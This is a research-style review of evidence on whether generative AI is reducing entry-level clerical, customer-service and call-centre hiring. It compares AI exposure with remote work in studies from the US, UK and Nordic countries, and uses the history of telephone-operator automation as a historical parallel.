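Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* that he had studied both occupations and firms in the UK. According to a summary in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), he found that highly exposed firms reduced employment and that the decline was concentrated in junior positions. This is less direct evidence than the American study of adopters, because a highly exposed firm may not have adopted any AI.

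*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British job advertisements were 5.5 percent lower in the second quarter of 2025 than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. That figure depends on how closely hiring would have followed those patterns without AI. Both headline results cover many kinds of work, so neither measures how much of the decline came from administrative or customer service jobs.

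### Fewer exposed jobs, and rewritten ones

Employers can also keep advertising a job but change what it involves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of change in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to assess whether AI could halve the time each task took. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

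To explain the fall, they grouped advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. If group g has a share s of all advertisements and an average exposure e, the change in overall exposure is

Σ Δs·e + Σ s·Δe + Σ Δs·Δe,

where s and e are the starting values and Δ marks a change. The first sum measures the shift to other kinds of job, the second the change in tasks within jobs, and the third their interaction.

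Suppose 60 percent of an employer's advertisements are for clerks, with an exposure of 0.6, and the rest are for porters, with an exposure of 0.2. Average exposure is 0.44. Later, only half are for clerks, and the clerks' exposure has dropped to 0.5 because the employer has removed some typing and added work with visitors. Average exposure is now 0.35. Of the 0.09 fall, the shift towards porters contributes 0.04 and the change in the clerical job contributes 0.06, while the interaction between the two changes offsets 0.01.

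In the actual data, shifts between jobs account for 52 percent of the decline in exposure since the third quarter of 2023, and rewritten jobs account for 39 percent. For senior jobs, about 71 percent of the decline came from shifts between jobs. Junior jobs had a more even mix, so beginners may face different work as well as fewer openings. These percentages don't measure job losses, because exposure can fall while employers hire more people. The headline results also don't separate clerical work from other work.

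Studies of job advertisements disagree about whether junior positions declined more than senior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 analysis by Simon, which found that entry-level advertisements fell by more than 35 percent after January 2023. They fell further in exposed jobs, where senior advertisements increased. Wang, Wei and Wang cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that junior and senior advertisements in highly exposed occupations had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The starting dates may explain part of the difference, because an analysis that begins in January 2023 misses the first months of the decline.

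### The case for remote work

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires from Revelio and 407 million job advertisements from Lightcast, covering the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level. There were 14 to 29 percent fewer entry-level hires in 2023–25 than in 2017–19, while senior hires rose by 5 to 21 percent.

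AI and remote work are both plausible causes, and they affect largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler measured AI exposure with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and remote work by the share of an occupation's advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least some work from home. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. A study that includes only one may therefore attribute the other's effect to it.

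The table shows the effects estimated separately and then together. Each figure is the change from 2017–19 to 2023–25, in percentage points, for an occupation with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Outcome | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41* | −1.69 | −1.42 |
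| Junior share of hires, by firm and occupation group | −1.59 | −0.45* | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Advertisements asking for three years' experience or less, by state and occupation | −0.63 | +0.11* | −1.04 | −1.12 |
| Advertisements asking for three years' experience or less, by firm and occupation group | −1.03 | −0.15* | −1.29 | −1.17 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The arithmetic behind the first row is simple. When a regression leaves out remote work, the AI estimate absorbs part of its effect:

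AI alone ≈ AI's own effect + ρ × remote work's effect,

where ρ is the correlation between the two measures. The study's statistics imply that ρ is about 0.67 in this comparison, which gives −0.41 + 0.67 × (−1.42) = −1.36, very close to the −1.34 in the table. On these figures, about 70 percent of AI's apparent effect belongs to remote work.

The remote-work estimate is also robust. For new hires, it stays negative and significant in each country and when any one of 18 occupational groups is removed. Lambert and Schindler also matched firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 with firms that hadn't but had similar exposure to both AI and remote work. The junior share of hires later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs.

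This strongly challenges studies that rely on exposure scores, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. The −0.41 estimate has a 95 percent range from about −1.1 to +0.3, so AI could still account for a sizable part of the decline. In Britain, where Klein Teeselink found an AI effect, both explanations hold up in the comparison by occupation (−0.92 for AI and −1.28 for remote work), but only remote work holds up in the comparison by firm. All these estimates compare occupations with one another, so they can't explain any part of the decline that all occupations share.

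### Why distance could make juniors less attractive

Lambert and Schindler explain the result with a model in which an employer hires juniors partly for what they will become. In simplified form, the value of a junior to the employer is

V = (output − supervision − wage + λS) / (r + λ + δ).

Here λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become senior, S is the value of a senior, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. The employer hires juniors in proportion to V. Remote work makes supervision more expensive and lowers λ by slowing learning. Under the model's assumptions, both changes shift hiring towards seniors.

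There is direct evidence that juniors learn more slowly when they work away from their colleagues. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues got 18.3 percent more feedback and wrote better code, and that younger staff gained the most. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, heard similar accounts in group interviews with about 760 employees of a financial services company. Juniors who worked remotely "were lost much longer", according to a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026).

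Two of the studies Lambert and Schindler cite cover work closer to the front office. Atkin and colleagues found in an experiment with data entry workers in India that working from home reduced productivity, partly because people learned more slowly. Aksoy and colleagues found that staff at a fully remote Turkish call-centre company were later more productive and less likely to leave if they had started with in-person training. A short period in the office may therefore solve much of the problem. If so, remote work would be a less lasting obstacle to hiring beginners than automation.

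Emanuel and colleagues (2026) also estimate that remote work can account for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. Lambert and Schindler report that the rise began before generative AI was in wide use and was concentrated in jobs that people can do remotely, not in those most exposed to AI. But the estimate covers only graduates, and Dominski and colleagues found the clearest fall in young employment among people without a degree. Remote work could therefore explain much of the rise in graduate unemployment without explaining much of the difficulty facing would-be receptionists.

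In the model, training should matter less in clerical jobs because few clerks reach senior posts. λ is therefore close to zero, and V is roughly (output − supervision − wage) / (r + δ). Slower learning towards promotion hardly changes V, but supervision costs can. Suppose a representative produces $50,000 a year, earns $40,000 and takes up $5,000 of a supervisor's time. If supervising her when she works from home raises that cost to $7,500, the employer's gain halves, and so does hiring. However, customer service software records calls and response times, so the extra cost may be smaller than for a junior analyst.

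### Replies to the remote-work study

*The Bottom Rung*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the regression was almost bound to favour remote work as the explanation. Advertisements record which employers offered remote jobs, while exposure scores only estimate what AI could do. When two correlated measures are in the same regression, their shared effect tends to be attributed to the more accurate one.

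Lambert and Schindler tested a version of this objection. They simulated a world in which AI caused the whole decline in the junior share and remote work caused none, then added random noise to the AI scores. When the scores were half noise, the typical simulation split the effect almost evenly, with −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work. The real figures are −0.41 and −1.42. By the same calculation, the AI scores would have to be roughly 90 percent noise to produce the real figures.

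But the errors in exposure scores may not be random. If employers that offered remote work also adopted AI early, the remote-work measure partly records AI adoption, and the simulation doesn't cover that case.

Another of the study's checks gives the critics more support. Lambert and Schindler replaced their measure of remote work with an index of whether people *can* do a job from home, which, like the AI scores, measures potential. With this index, AI's effect on the junior share of hires returned, at −1.17 by occupation and −1.23 by firm, both statistically significant. Remote work still had an effect in both comparisons (−2.54 and −1.22). The results were weaker for advertisements and for an AI measure based on the use of Claude. The finding that AI's effect nearly disappears therefore depends partly on how researchers measure remote work, and the most likely reading is that AI and remote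 work both contributed.

Cappelli doubts both explanations. He told Fortune that the study has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker ones of AI use. He thinks many employers use AI as an excuse for not hiring, and that others paused entry-level recruitment to see what AI could do. At the employers that paused, AI would have reduced hiring without doing any of the work, much as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest.

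Their study of adopters is less open to the remote-work objection because its main result doesn't rely on exposure scores. Junior employment at adopters also kept pace with junior employment at other firms in 2021 and 2022, when remote work was already common. Still, large firms in professional services and information probably offer more remote work than most, and remote work may have taken time to affect hiring. Both studies use Revelio's records, so a natural next step would be to include firms' adoption of AI and of remote work in the same regression.

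### Comparing home-based and front-desk jobs

Front-office work is a useful test because similar jobs differ in where people do them. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the hiring of beginners.

| Job | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service from home | Large fall | Large fall |
| Customer service in a call centre | Large fall | Little change |
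| Reception | Some fall, since AI can take calls and bookings but not greet visitors | Little change |
| Hotel check-in | Smaller fall | Little change |

The best way to test the remote-work explanation is to compare customer service representatives who answer the same kinds of call, some at home and some in a call centre. Comparing customer service with reception is less reliable, because the jobs also differ in how much of the work AI can do and how easily an employer can move them abroad. Lambert and Schindler's published results include neither comparison.

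The closest evidence is the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a gap for young workers even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as reception. Remote work can't easily explain that gap. In the household survey, controlling for remote work reduced Dominski and colleagues' estimate but didn't eliminate it, so remote work and automation may both contribute.

Lambert and Schindler's results also change most when they leave out office and administrative jobs. In the comparison by firm, the remote-work estimate shrinks from −1.57 to −1.14, while the AI estimate more than doubles, from −0.45 to −1.03, and becomes statistically significant. In the comparison by occupation, the AI estimate goes from −0.41 to −0.88, though the evidence is weaker. The estimates for advertisements hardly change.

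Office jobs therefore help make AI's effect on hiring look small, and this could happen in two ways. Home-based office jobs may have shifted towards experienced staff while front-desk jobs didn't, as the remote-work explanation predicts. Or the junior share may be a poor measure of hiring in clerical work, where most recruits are junior. If a call centre hires 100 people one year, 90 of them junior, and 50 the next, 45 of them junior, the junior share stays at 90 percent even though half the openings for beginners have gone. Counts of junior hires in each clerical occupation could distinguish between the two explanations, but the published estimates can't.

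Recent timing fits AI somewhat better than remote work. The share of advertisements offering remote work has been broadly stable since 2022, while the gap in young employment in the payroll data was still widening in 2026. Remote work could still have a delayed effect as employers gradually give up on training beginners at a distance. Lambert and Schindler limit their conclusions to the period their data cover, which ends in 2025, before AI agents came into wide use at work.

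## Evidence from other countries

Workers in other rich countries use the same chatbots as Americans, so if AI is making it harder for beginners to get hired, the effect should appear there too. The best foreign data come from the Nordic countries, where employers report every employee to the authorities, so researchers can count the whole workforce. Finnish and Norwegian records show little sign that young workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind. Young Danish workers in these occupations have fallen behind, but no more at workplaces that promote AI than at others. A Swedish study reports a decline like the American one, although its outdated occupation codes may have created part of that decline. In poorer countries, the main concern is call-centre work, which has begun to shrink worldwide.

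### Five Nordic studies

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers and workplaces that use AI chatbots with those that don't. The other four studies rely on exposure scores and use versions of the within-firm comparison from the American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) covers Finland, *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) and *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) cover Norway, and *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) covers Sweden.

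| Study | Data end | Young workers | Employment in exposed occupations, or at workplaces that encourage AI, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | December 2024 | Early-career staff | No difference |
| Facius and Iacono, Norway | March 2025 | Ages 22–25 | Small fall, not statistically significant |
| Lodefalk and colleagues, Sweden | June 2025 | Ages 22–25 | −1.0 log points on average (95% range −1.4 to −0.6), about −5.5 by early 2025 |
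| Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Finland | September 2025 | Ages 22–25 and 26–30 | No fall, perhaps a slight rise |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway | February 2026 | Ages 21–30 | +2.1 log points (−2.2 to +6.5) |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway | February 2026 | Ages 22–25, full-time | About −3 log points on average (−15 to +8), about −35 by February 2026 |

### Danish workplaces with and without AI

Of the five studies, only the Danish one has data on who uses AI. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered a survey about chatbots, and the researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and jobs. The respondents came from 11 exposed occupations, including customer support and office clerk jobs.

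Employment among young Danes in exposed occupations weakened after ChatGPT's release, as it did among young Americans. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no unusual change in hires, departures or total employment, including among early-career staff. Results were similar for individual occupations. For workers who used chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent. That bound covers workers of all ages, so it doesn't measure beginners' chances of getting hired.

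This is good evidence that staff use of chatbots didn't cause the Danish decline, but weaker evidence about AI in general. About 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work even at workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, so the study compares workplaces with more chatbot use to workplaces with less. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their method would miss employers who cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later, which is what Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect happened in the United States. A staff survey is also a poor way to detect an AI agent that answers customers directly, since no employee needs to use it.

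Encouragingly for people who want clerical jobs, chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have recently changed occupation. This pattern was strongest among people now working in IT support, weaker among office clerks, and absent in customer support, where staff mostly work within their employer's own systems. Chatbots may have given the newcomers knowledge they lacked. However, the survey covered only people who already had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it leaves out applicants whom employers turned down.

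### What the Finnish and Norwegian results can exclude

Kauhanen and Rouvinen used tax records covering an average of 1.29 million private-sector employees a month. The number of employees aged 26 to 30 fell modestly after 2022, by about as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed. They show their margins of error only in charts and give no separate result for clerical work.

Facius and Iacono estimate small negative effects. They also reran one of their analyses with false starting dates before ChatGPT's release. For most age groups, the false dates produced larger effects than the real date did, which suggests that at least part of the apparent decline came from older trends.

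Hernæs and Kostøl have the most recent data. Taken at face value, their range for ages 21 to 30 rules out a gap close to the 19 percent found in the American payroll data. But exposed and less exposed occupations in Norway were already moving apart before ChatGPT's release, sometimes by more than they did afterwards. If shifts unrelated to AI after the release could be as large as the largest shift before it, the range widens to between −48 and +56 log points and rules out almost nothing.

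The Norwegian study's estimate for hiring is also imprecise. New hires aged 21 to 30 fell by an estimated 4 log points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, with a range from −21 to +12. Hiring of young Norwegians in the most exposed occupations could therefore have dropped by nearly a fifth relative to the least exposed without the study detecting it.

The result for ages 22 to 25 is more worrying. Employment in the most and least exposed occupations moved together until early 2025, but by February 2026 it had fallen by about 35 log points, or 30 percent, in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. A fall that large should also have reduced employment in exposed occupations for ages 21 to 30, but it held up. The difference may come from the sample for ages 22 to 25, which includes only full-time staff at firms with at least ten workers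 in every age group. Hernæs and Kostøl treat the gap as an emerging pattern because it is based on ten months of noisy data.

The study also counts customer service agents separately. The number aged 21 to 30 ended close to its October 2022 level, while the number of older agents grew. This resembles the American pattern but is much milder. The study doesn't report a result for young office clerks, and a decline among them could easily go unnoticed in the total, because most young private-sector workers in the most exposed fifth are in IT, sales and finance.

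### The Swedish decline and its occupation codes

Lodefalk and colleagues compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest at the same employers. Little changed for young workers until 2024. By the first half of 2025, employment in the exposed quarter had fallen 5.5 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 and 4.9 percent among those aged 26 to 30, relative to other occupations. It had risen 1.3 percent among people over 50.

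It is also the only one of these studies to report on receptionists. Young receptionists and customer service agents declined in number while older ones did not, though both series are noisy. The number of payroll administrators aged 22 to 25 fell much more steeply, to about 60 percent of its earlier level by early 2025.

A serious weakness of these results is that the occupation records Lodefalk and colleagues used end in 2023, so for 2024 and 2025 they assigned each worker an occupation from 2023 or earlier. A graduate who left a shop for a payroll office in 2024 still counts as a shop assistant. The researchers argue that such errors would make the decline look smaller, but the errors could also produce an apparent decline where none occurred.

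Suppose an employer always has 40 payroll clerks aged 22 to 25. Each year ten of them turn 26, and the employer replaces them with ten graduates who used to work in shops. If the analysis uses each worker's 2023 occupation, it still counts the new clerks as shop workers, so the number of young clerks appears to fall to 30 in 2024 and 20 in 2025 when it is still 40. This error starts in 2024, grows over time and is largest for the youngest workers, who change occupation most often. The decline in the study has the same timing and age pattern. Repeating the analysis with occupation records from 2024 and 2025 would show how much of the decline is real.

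Central banks and statistical offices elsewhere have also reached different conclusions. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations while total headcount held steady, so a study that counted only jobs would have missed the decline. Statistics Canada reported in November 2026 that it had found no broad evidence of an AI effect. Neither main result covers clerical or customer service work separately.

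### Why the results might differ from the American ones

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that dismissal rules may explain the difference, since Finnish employers can't replace staff as quickly as American ones. But strict rules protect people who already have jobs and give employers more reason to shrink by not hiring, which should make things worse for beginners. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a direct test by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, who found across 39 countries that AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stricter. In Denmark, where dismissal is about as easy as in the United States, young workers in exposed occupations did lose ground, but workplaces that encouraged AI were not responsible.

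Apprenticeships could protect beginners by committing employers to train them, but none of the Nordic studies tests this. The closest evidence is a Swiss study by Daniel Goller and colleagues, which Kauhanen and Rouvinen summarise. After ChatGPT's release, young people searched much less for apprenticeships that require strong language and reasoning skills. The number of contracts didn't immediately fall, but the quality of applicants for commercial apprenticeships did. Some of the decline in the number of young clerks could therefore be because young people are avoiding office careers, even where employers still want to hire them.

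Slow adoption is an unlikely explanation. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025. The Finnish figure was 37 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. An American survey cited by Kauhanen and Rouvinen put the figure at 46 percent in mid-2025 and 36 percent that December. But these figures are workers' reports of their own use, so American companies could still be ahead in using AI agents to answer customers.

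The end dates of the data explain some of the difference. In the American household survey, the decline for young workers was only 3 to 5 percent by 2025 and reached 8 percent in 2026, after four of the five Nordic datasets had ended. But the gap in the American payroll data was already 15 percent in July 2025, when the Finnish data still showed no gap. Norway's figures for early 2026 are inconclusive because the results for ages 21 to 30 and ages 22 to 25 conflict.

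The American decline may also have causes other than AI, such as rising interest rates. Sweden helps separate the two because its central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues analysed 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements, which carry their own occupation codes and so avoid the problem with the employment records. Advertisements for exposed occupations fell about 12 percent relative to others after the first rate rise. They fell another 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. With the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, however, more of the decline came after ChatGPT's release.

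The same job advertisements are evidence against remote work as the main cause, since remote work would have reduced advertisements for exposed jobs more in occupations that people can do from home. After ChatGPT's release, those advertisements fell by about 21 percent in occupations that people can't do from home, a statistically significant drop, but showed no further decline in occupations that people can do from home.

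The mix of jobs may be another reason the American and Nordic results differ, but this is still untested. Dominski and colleagues traced much of the American decline to office and customer service work, while the Nordic studies mostly combine all exposed occupations. American companies can also send English-language calls to the Philippines or India, where few people speak Finnish or Norwegian. Offshoring could therefore have removed entry-level jobs in the United States that remained in the Nordic countries. Applying Dominski and colleagues' breakdown by occupation to Nordic records would at least show whether employment of young clerks and customer service staff declined there too.

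### Countries that sell call-centre work

A call-centre job serving foreign customers can be a young person's first formal job in the Philippines or India, with a contract and regular pay. Many more people want these jobs than get them. In the Philippine trial of AI interviewers described earlier, fewer than one in ten interviewed applicants got an offer.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries. But the few exposed jobs in poorer countries are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have led women and young people into lasting work, according to an International Labour Organization paper cited in Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*.

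Revelio Labs found that worldwide call-centre employment in mid-2026 was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Quarterly headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing.

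The exact size of the decline is uncertain because Revelio's data come largely from online career profiles, which have the gaps and delays described earlier. Payroll counts from the Philippines and India would be a better check and would show how much of the global loss fell on each country.

A worldwide total helps separate automation from relocation. If a company moves 100 jobs from Ohio to Manila, American employment falls but the global count stays the same. Relocation could still reduce Revelio's total if the new workers in Manila were less likely to have online profiles than the workers they replaced. A general slump is also an unlikely cause in middle-income countries, since other office work there kept growing. AI, older self-service software and weaker demand specifically for phone support all remain plausible causes.

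TP, a global call-centre company, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts. The head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could reduce customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent. These are targets and forecasts, and both companies could meet them partly by moving work to cheaper countries, so they don't show how much work AI will take over from staff. A proper test would follow the same clients' customer contacts over time and record how many were resolved by AI alone, how many went to staff, and where those staff worked.

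For applicants, the end of growth may matter more than the decline. A fall of 5.3 percent in two and a half years is about 2 percent a year. If 60 of every 100 call-centre workers leave each year, the industry estimate used earlier, an employer with 100 workers that shrinks by 2 percent still hires 58 people. The same employer growing by 5 percent would hire 65. Going from growth to decline therefore cuts openings by 11 percent, and five of the seven lost openings come from the end of growth.

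People who leave call centres rarely get the office jobs that are still growing. Revelio Labs found that 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

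## What losing a first office job does to later careers

The harm from missing out on a first office job depends on where the job would have led and what the person does instead. Some clerical jobs lead workers without degrees to better-paid ones, though it is unclear how often. The closest historical test is the mechanisation of American telephone exchanges. Operators who lost their jobs were still worse off a decade later, while the young women who came after them mostly found other work. Recent graduates in AI-exposed subjects have started on lower pay, but there are no comparable figures for school-leavers.

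### How often clerical work leads upward

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Opportunity@Work, a non-profit that campaigns against unnecessary degree requirements, have mapped how workers without degrees move between jobs. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, sort occupations into three groups: low-paid "origin" occupations, such as receptionist, teller and cashier; "gateway" occupations, such as customer service, which can lead to better-paid work; and the better-paid "destination" occupations themselves, such as human resources assistant and sales representative. The Financial Times' *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?* lists data entry clerks among the origin jobs, and administrative assistants and bookkeeping clerks among the gateways.

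A receptionist on this career path must therefore make two moves, and the first is often into customer service, where the number of young workers has fallen most.

The map is based on 130 million job moves between 2015 and 2024, according to *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), prepared for a Senate subcommittee. That number is a national estimate scaled up from the Current Population Survey, which follows each household for at most 16 months. The survey can show that receptionists often become customer service representatives and that these representatives often become human resources assistants, but it can't show how many receptionists make both moves.

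Of about 70 million workers without a four-year degree, more than 23 million moved along a path to higher pay over ten years, or roughly 3 percent a year. The figure covers all kinds of work, so it doesn't measure how many clerks move up, how much more they earn or how many stay where they are.

But few bank tellers or call-centre workers move into better-paid office jobs, according to the narrower Burning Glass Institute and Revelio Labs figures cited earlier. Still, even the first step up has some value, since median pay is about 18 percent (nearly $6,800 a year) higher for customer service representatives than for receptionists.

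Earnings rose slowly for workers without degrees long before generative AI. Debroy testified to a House committee that those who were 25 in 1989 were only just earning at 55 what graduates of the same generation had earned at 25.

Heck and colleagues count nearly 11 million workers without degrees who hold jobs in gateway occupations with high observed exposure to AI. Almost 8 million of them work in six occupations. About half of the routes from gateway to destination jobs are also highly exposed. These figures show where AI could change careers, but they are not evidence that it has blocked any.

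Heck worries even more about jobs that survive but no longer let workers build skills. A representative learns to calm angry customers by dealing with them, and she may never learn it if she only supervises an AI agent. This is plausible but untested. The best evidence on AI assistants suggests that workers can learn while using them, since support staff in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond kept some of their improvement when the AI was down. But those workers still handled every chat themselves rather than supervising an agent.

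### How telephone exchanges lost their operators

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and many stayed only briefly. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, recorded turnover of up to 40 percent a year, so keeping 100 positions filled could mean hiring 400 women over a decade. As a result, nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

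Mechanical switching let callers dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T records and local newspapers to date each city's switch to dial service, known as a cutover. Preparations took two or three years, but the cutover took a few minutes.

Similar cities switched at very different times. In Massachusetts, the mill town of Lawrence switched in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare changes in cities that had switched with changes in those that hadn't. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so they allowed for trends that differ by city size. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

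The number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to automated exchanges. Telephone companies still needed some operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies, but this work was harder and went to older, more experienced women. Young, white, American-born women held 68.5 percent of operator jobs in the telephone industry in 1920 and 27.8 percent in 1940.

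### The operators who lost their jobs

These women were hard to follow because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that hadn't. The drop in employment was clearest among women who had been over 25 at the start, who were about 7 points less likely to have a job. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations typically paid 5 to 6 percent less than those of operators in cities that hadn't switched. This comparison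 uses the usual pay in each occupation, not each woman's earnings, so it wouldn't capture pay cuts within an occupation.

A 1933 government survey gives some idea of where displaced telephone operators went. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with a telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical work and seven at other employers' private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

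### The young women who came later

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The share of all young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed (+0.03 points).

This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9 points. That interval includes a fall of 0.66 points, which would mean that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can rule out such a fall only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level.

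The jobs these women held give a clearer picture. The table shows how each occupation's share of young working women changed after a cutover.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20, points | Ages 21–25, points |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.49* | +0.55 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21* | −0.31* |
| Sales clerk | +0.18* | −0.02* |
| Restaurant work | +1.20 | +0.44 |
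| Usual pay of all occupations held | −1.9% | −0.2%* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Women in their early twenties moved mainly into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers moved mainly into restaurant work, which paid less. A 1.9 percent fall in usual pay looks small because it is spread over all working teenagers, most of whom would never have been operators. If it came entirely from the 1.88 percent who lost the chance to be operators, each of them would have lost a great deal of pay, so some of the fall probably reflects other changes or random variation.

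Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have hired a stenographer to take patient notes. Cheaper phone calls can't explain the growth, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover. Wages in the other jobs didn't clearly fall, though the data are too noisy to rule out a change of 10 percent.

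The recovery also depended on the local economy. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after cutovers.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Telephone operators, like today's customer service staff, dealt with callers all day and had high turnover, and both jobs have given many young people a start. Automation at the exchanges removed the simple calls and left the difficult ones to experienced staff, and AI agents may now do the same.

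But most people affected today resemble the later cohorts more than the displaced operators, because American employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed clerks. If the same pattern held, most of those young people would find other work, and the youngest would be most likely to find it in restaurants.

The greatest difference is that a would-be receptionist today has less chance of finding another office job than a would-be telephone operator had in 1930. Mechanical switching automated only one task, and office work was growing quickly, so a woman who couldn't become an operator could become a typist. AI can do parts of reception, customer service, bookkeeping and secretarial work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office employment to shrink.

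The speed of automation could make its effects on young workers better or worse. Each local cutover to dial service was sudden, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that slower automation gives young people more time to choose other careers. Nationally, however, the change was very slow. Dial service reached 32 percent of the Bell system's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. In separate research, Feigenbaum and Gross found that it took so long because AT&T first had to reorganise much of its business around the new equipment. Companies can install AI software in every city in the same year, though they may face similar delays in reorganising their work.

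Operators were also an unusual group. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and the young white women it hired may have had more alternatives than other women did.

The study has less evidence on later careers than on first jobs. The census shows that a 19-year-old was waiting tables after a cutover, but not whether she would otherwise have been an operator or what she earned at 40. Women aged 26 to 35 in later cohorts were no less likely to work than before, which is reassuring about employment but doesn't show whether their pay fell.

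### Graduates in restaurants and shops

In September 2026, Fortune reported that graduates in AI-exposed subjects were working in restaurants and shops (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*). The article is based on two Census Bureau papers. The one about graduates appears to be *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026).

Orr and his coauthors measured each college subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates typically held before ChatGPT, then used graduates' employment and earnings records to see what changed. According to Gioino, graduates in the most exposed tenth of subjects became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job one quarter after graduation. Initial earnings for those with jobs fell by 13 percent.

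About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates. The other half came from graduates moving into other industries, mainly low-paying ones such as restaurants and retail. The gaps in pay and employment narrow over time but remain substantial years later for the most exposed subjects.

*You're (not) Hired*, Tucker's study of hiring by industry, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries within each state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Gioino reports that the number of hires had largely recovered by early 2025, but the base of jobs was smaller, as would happen after a one-off cut in jobs.

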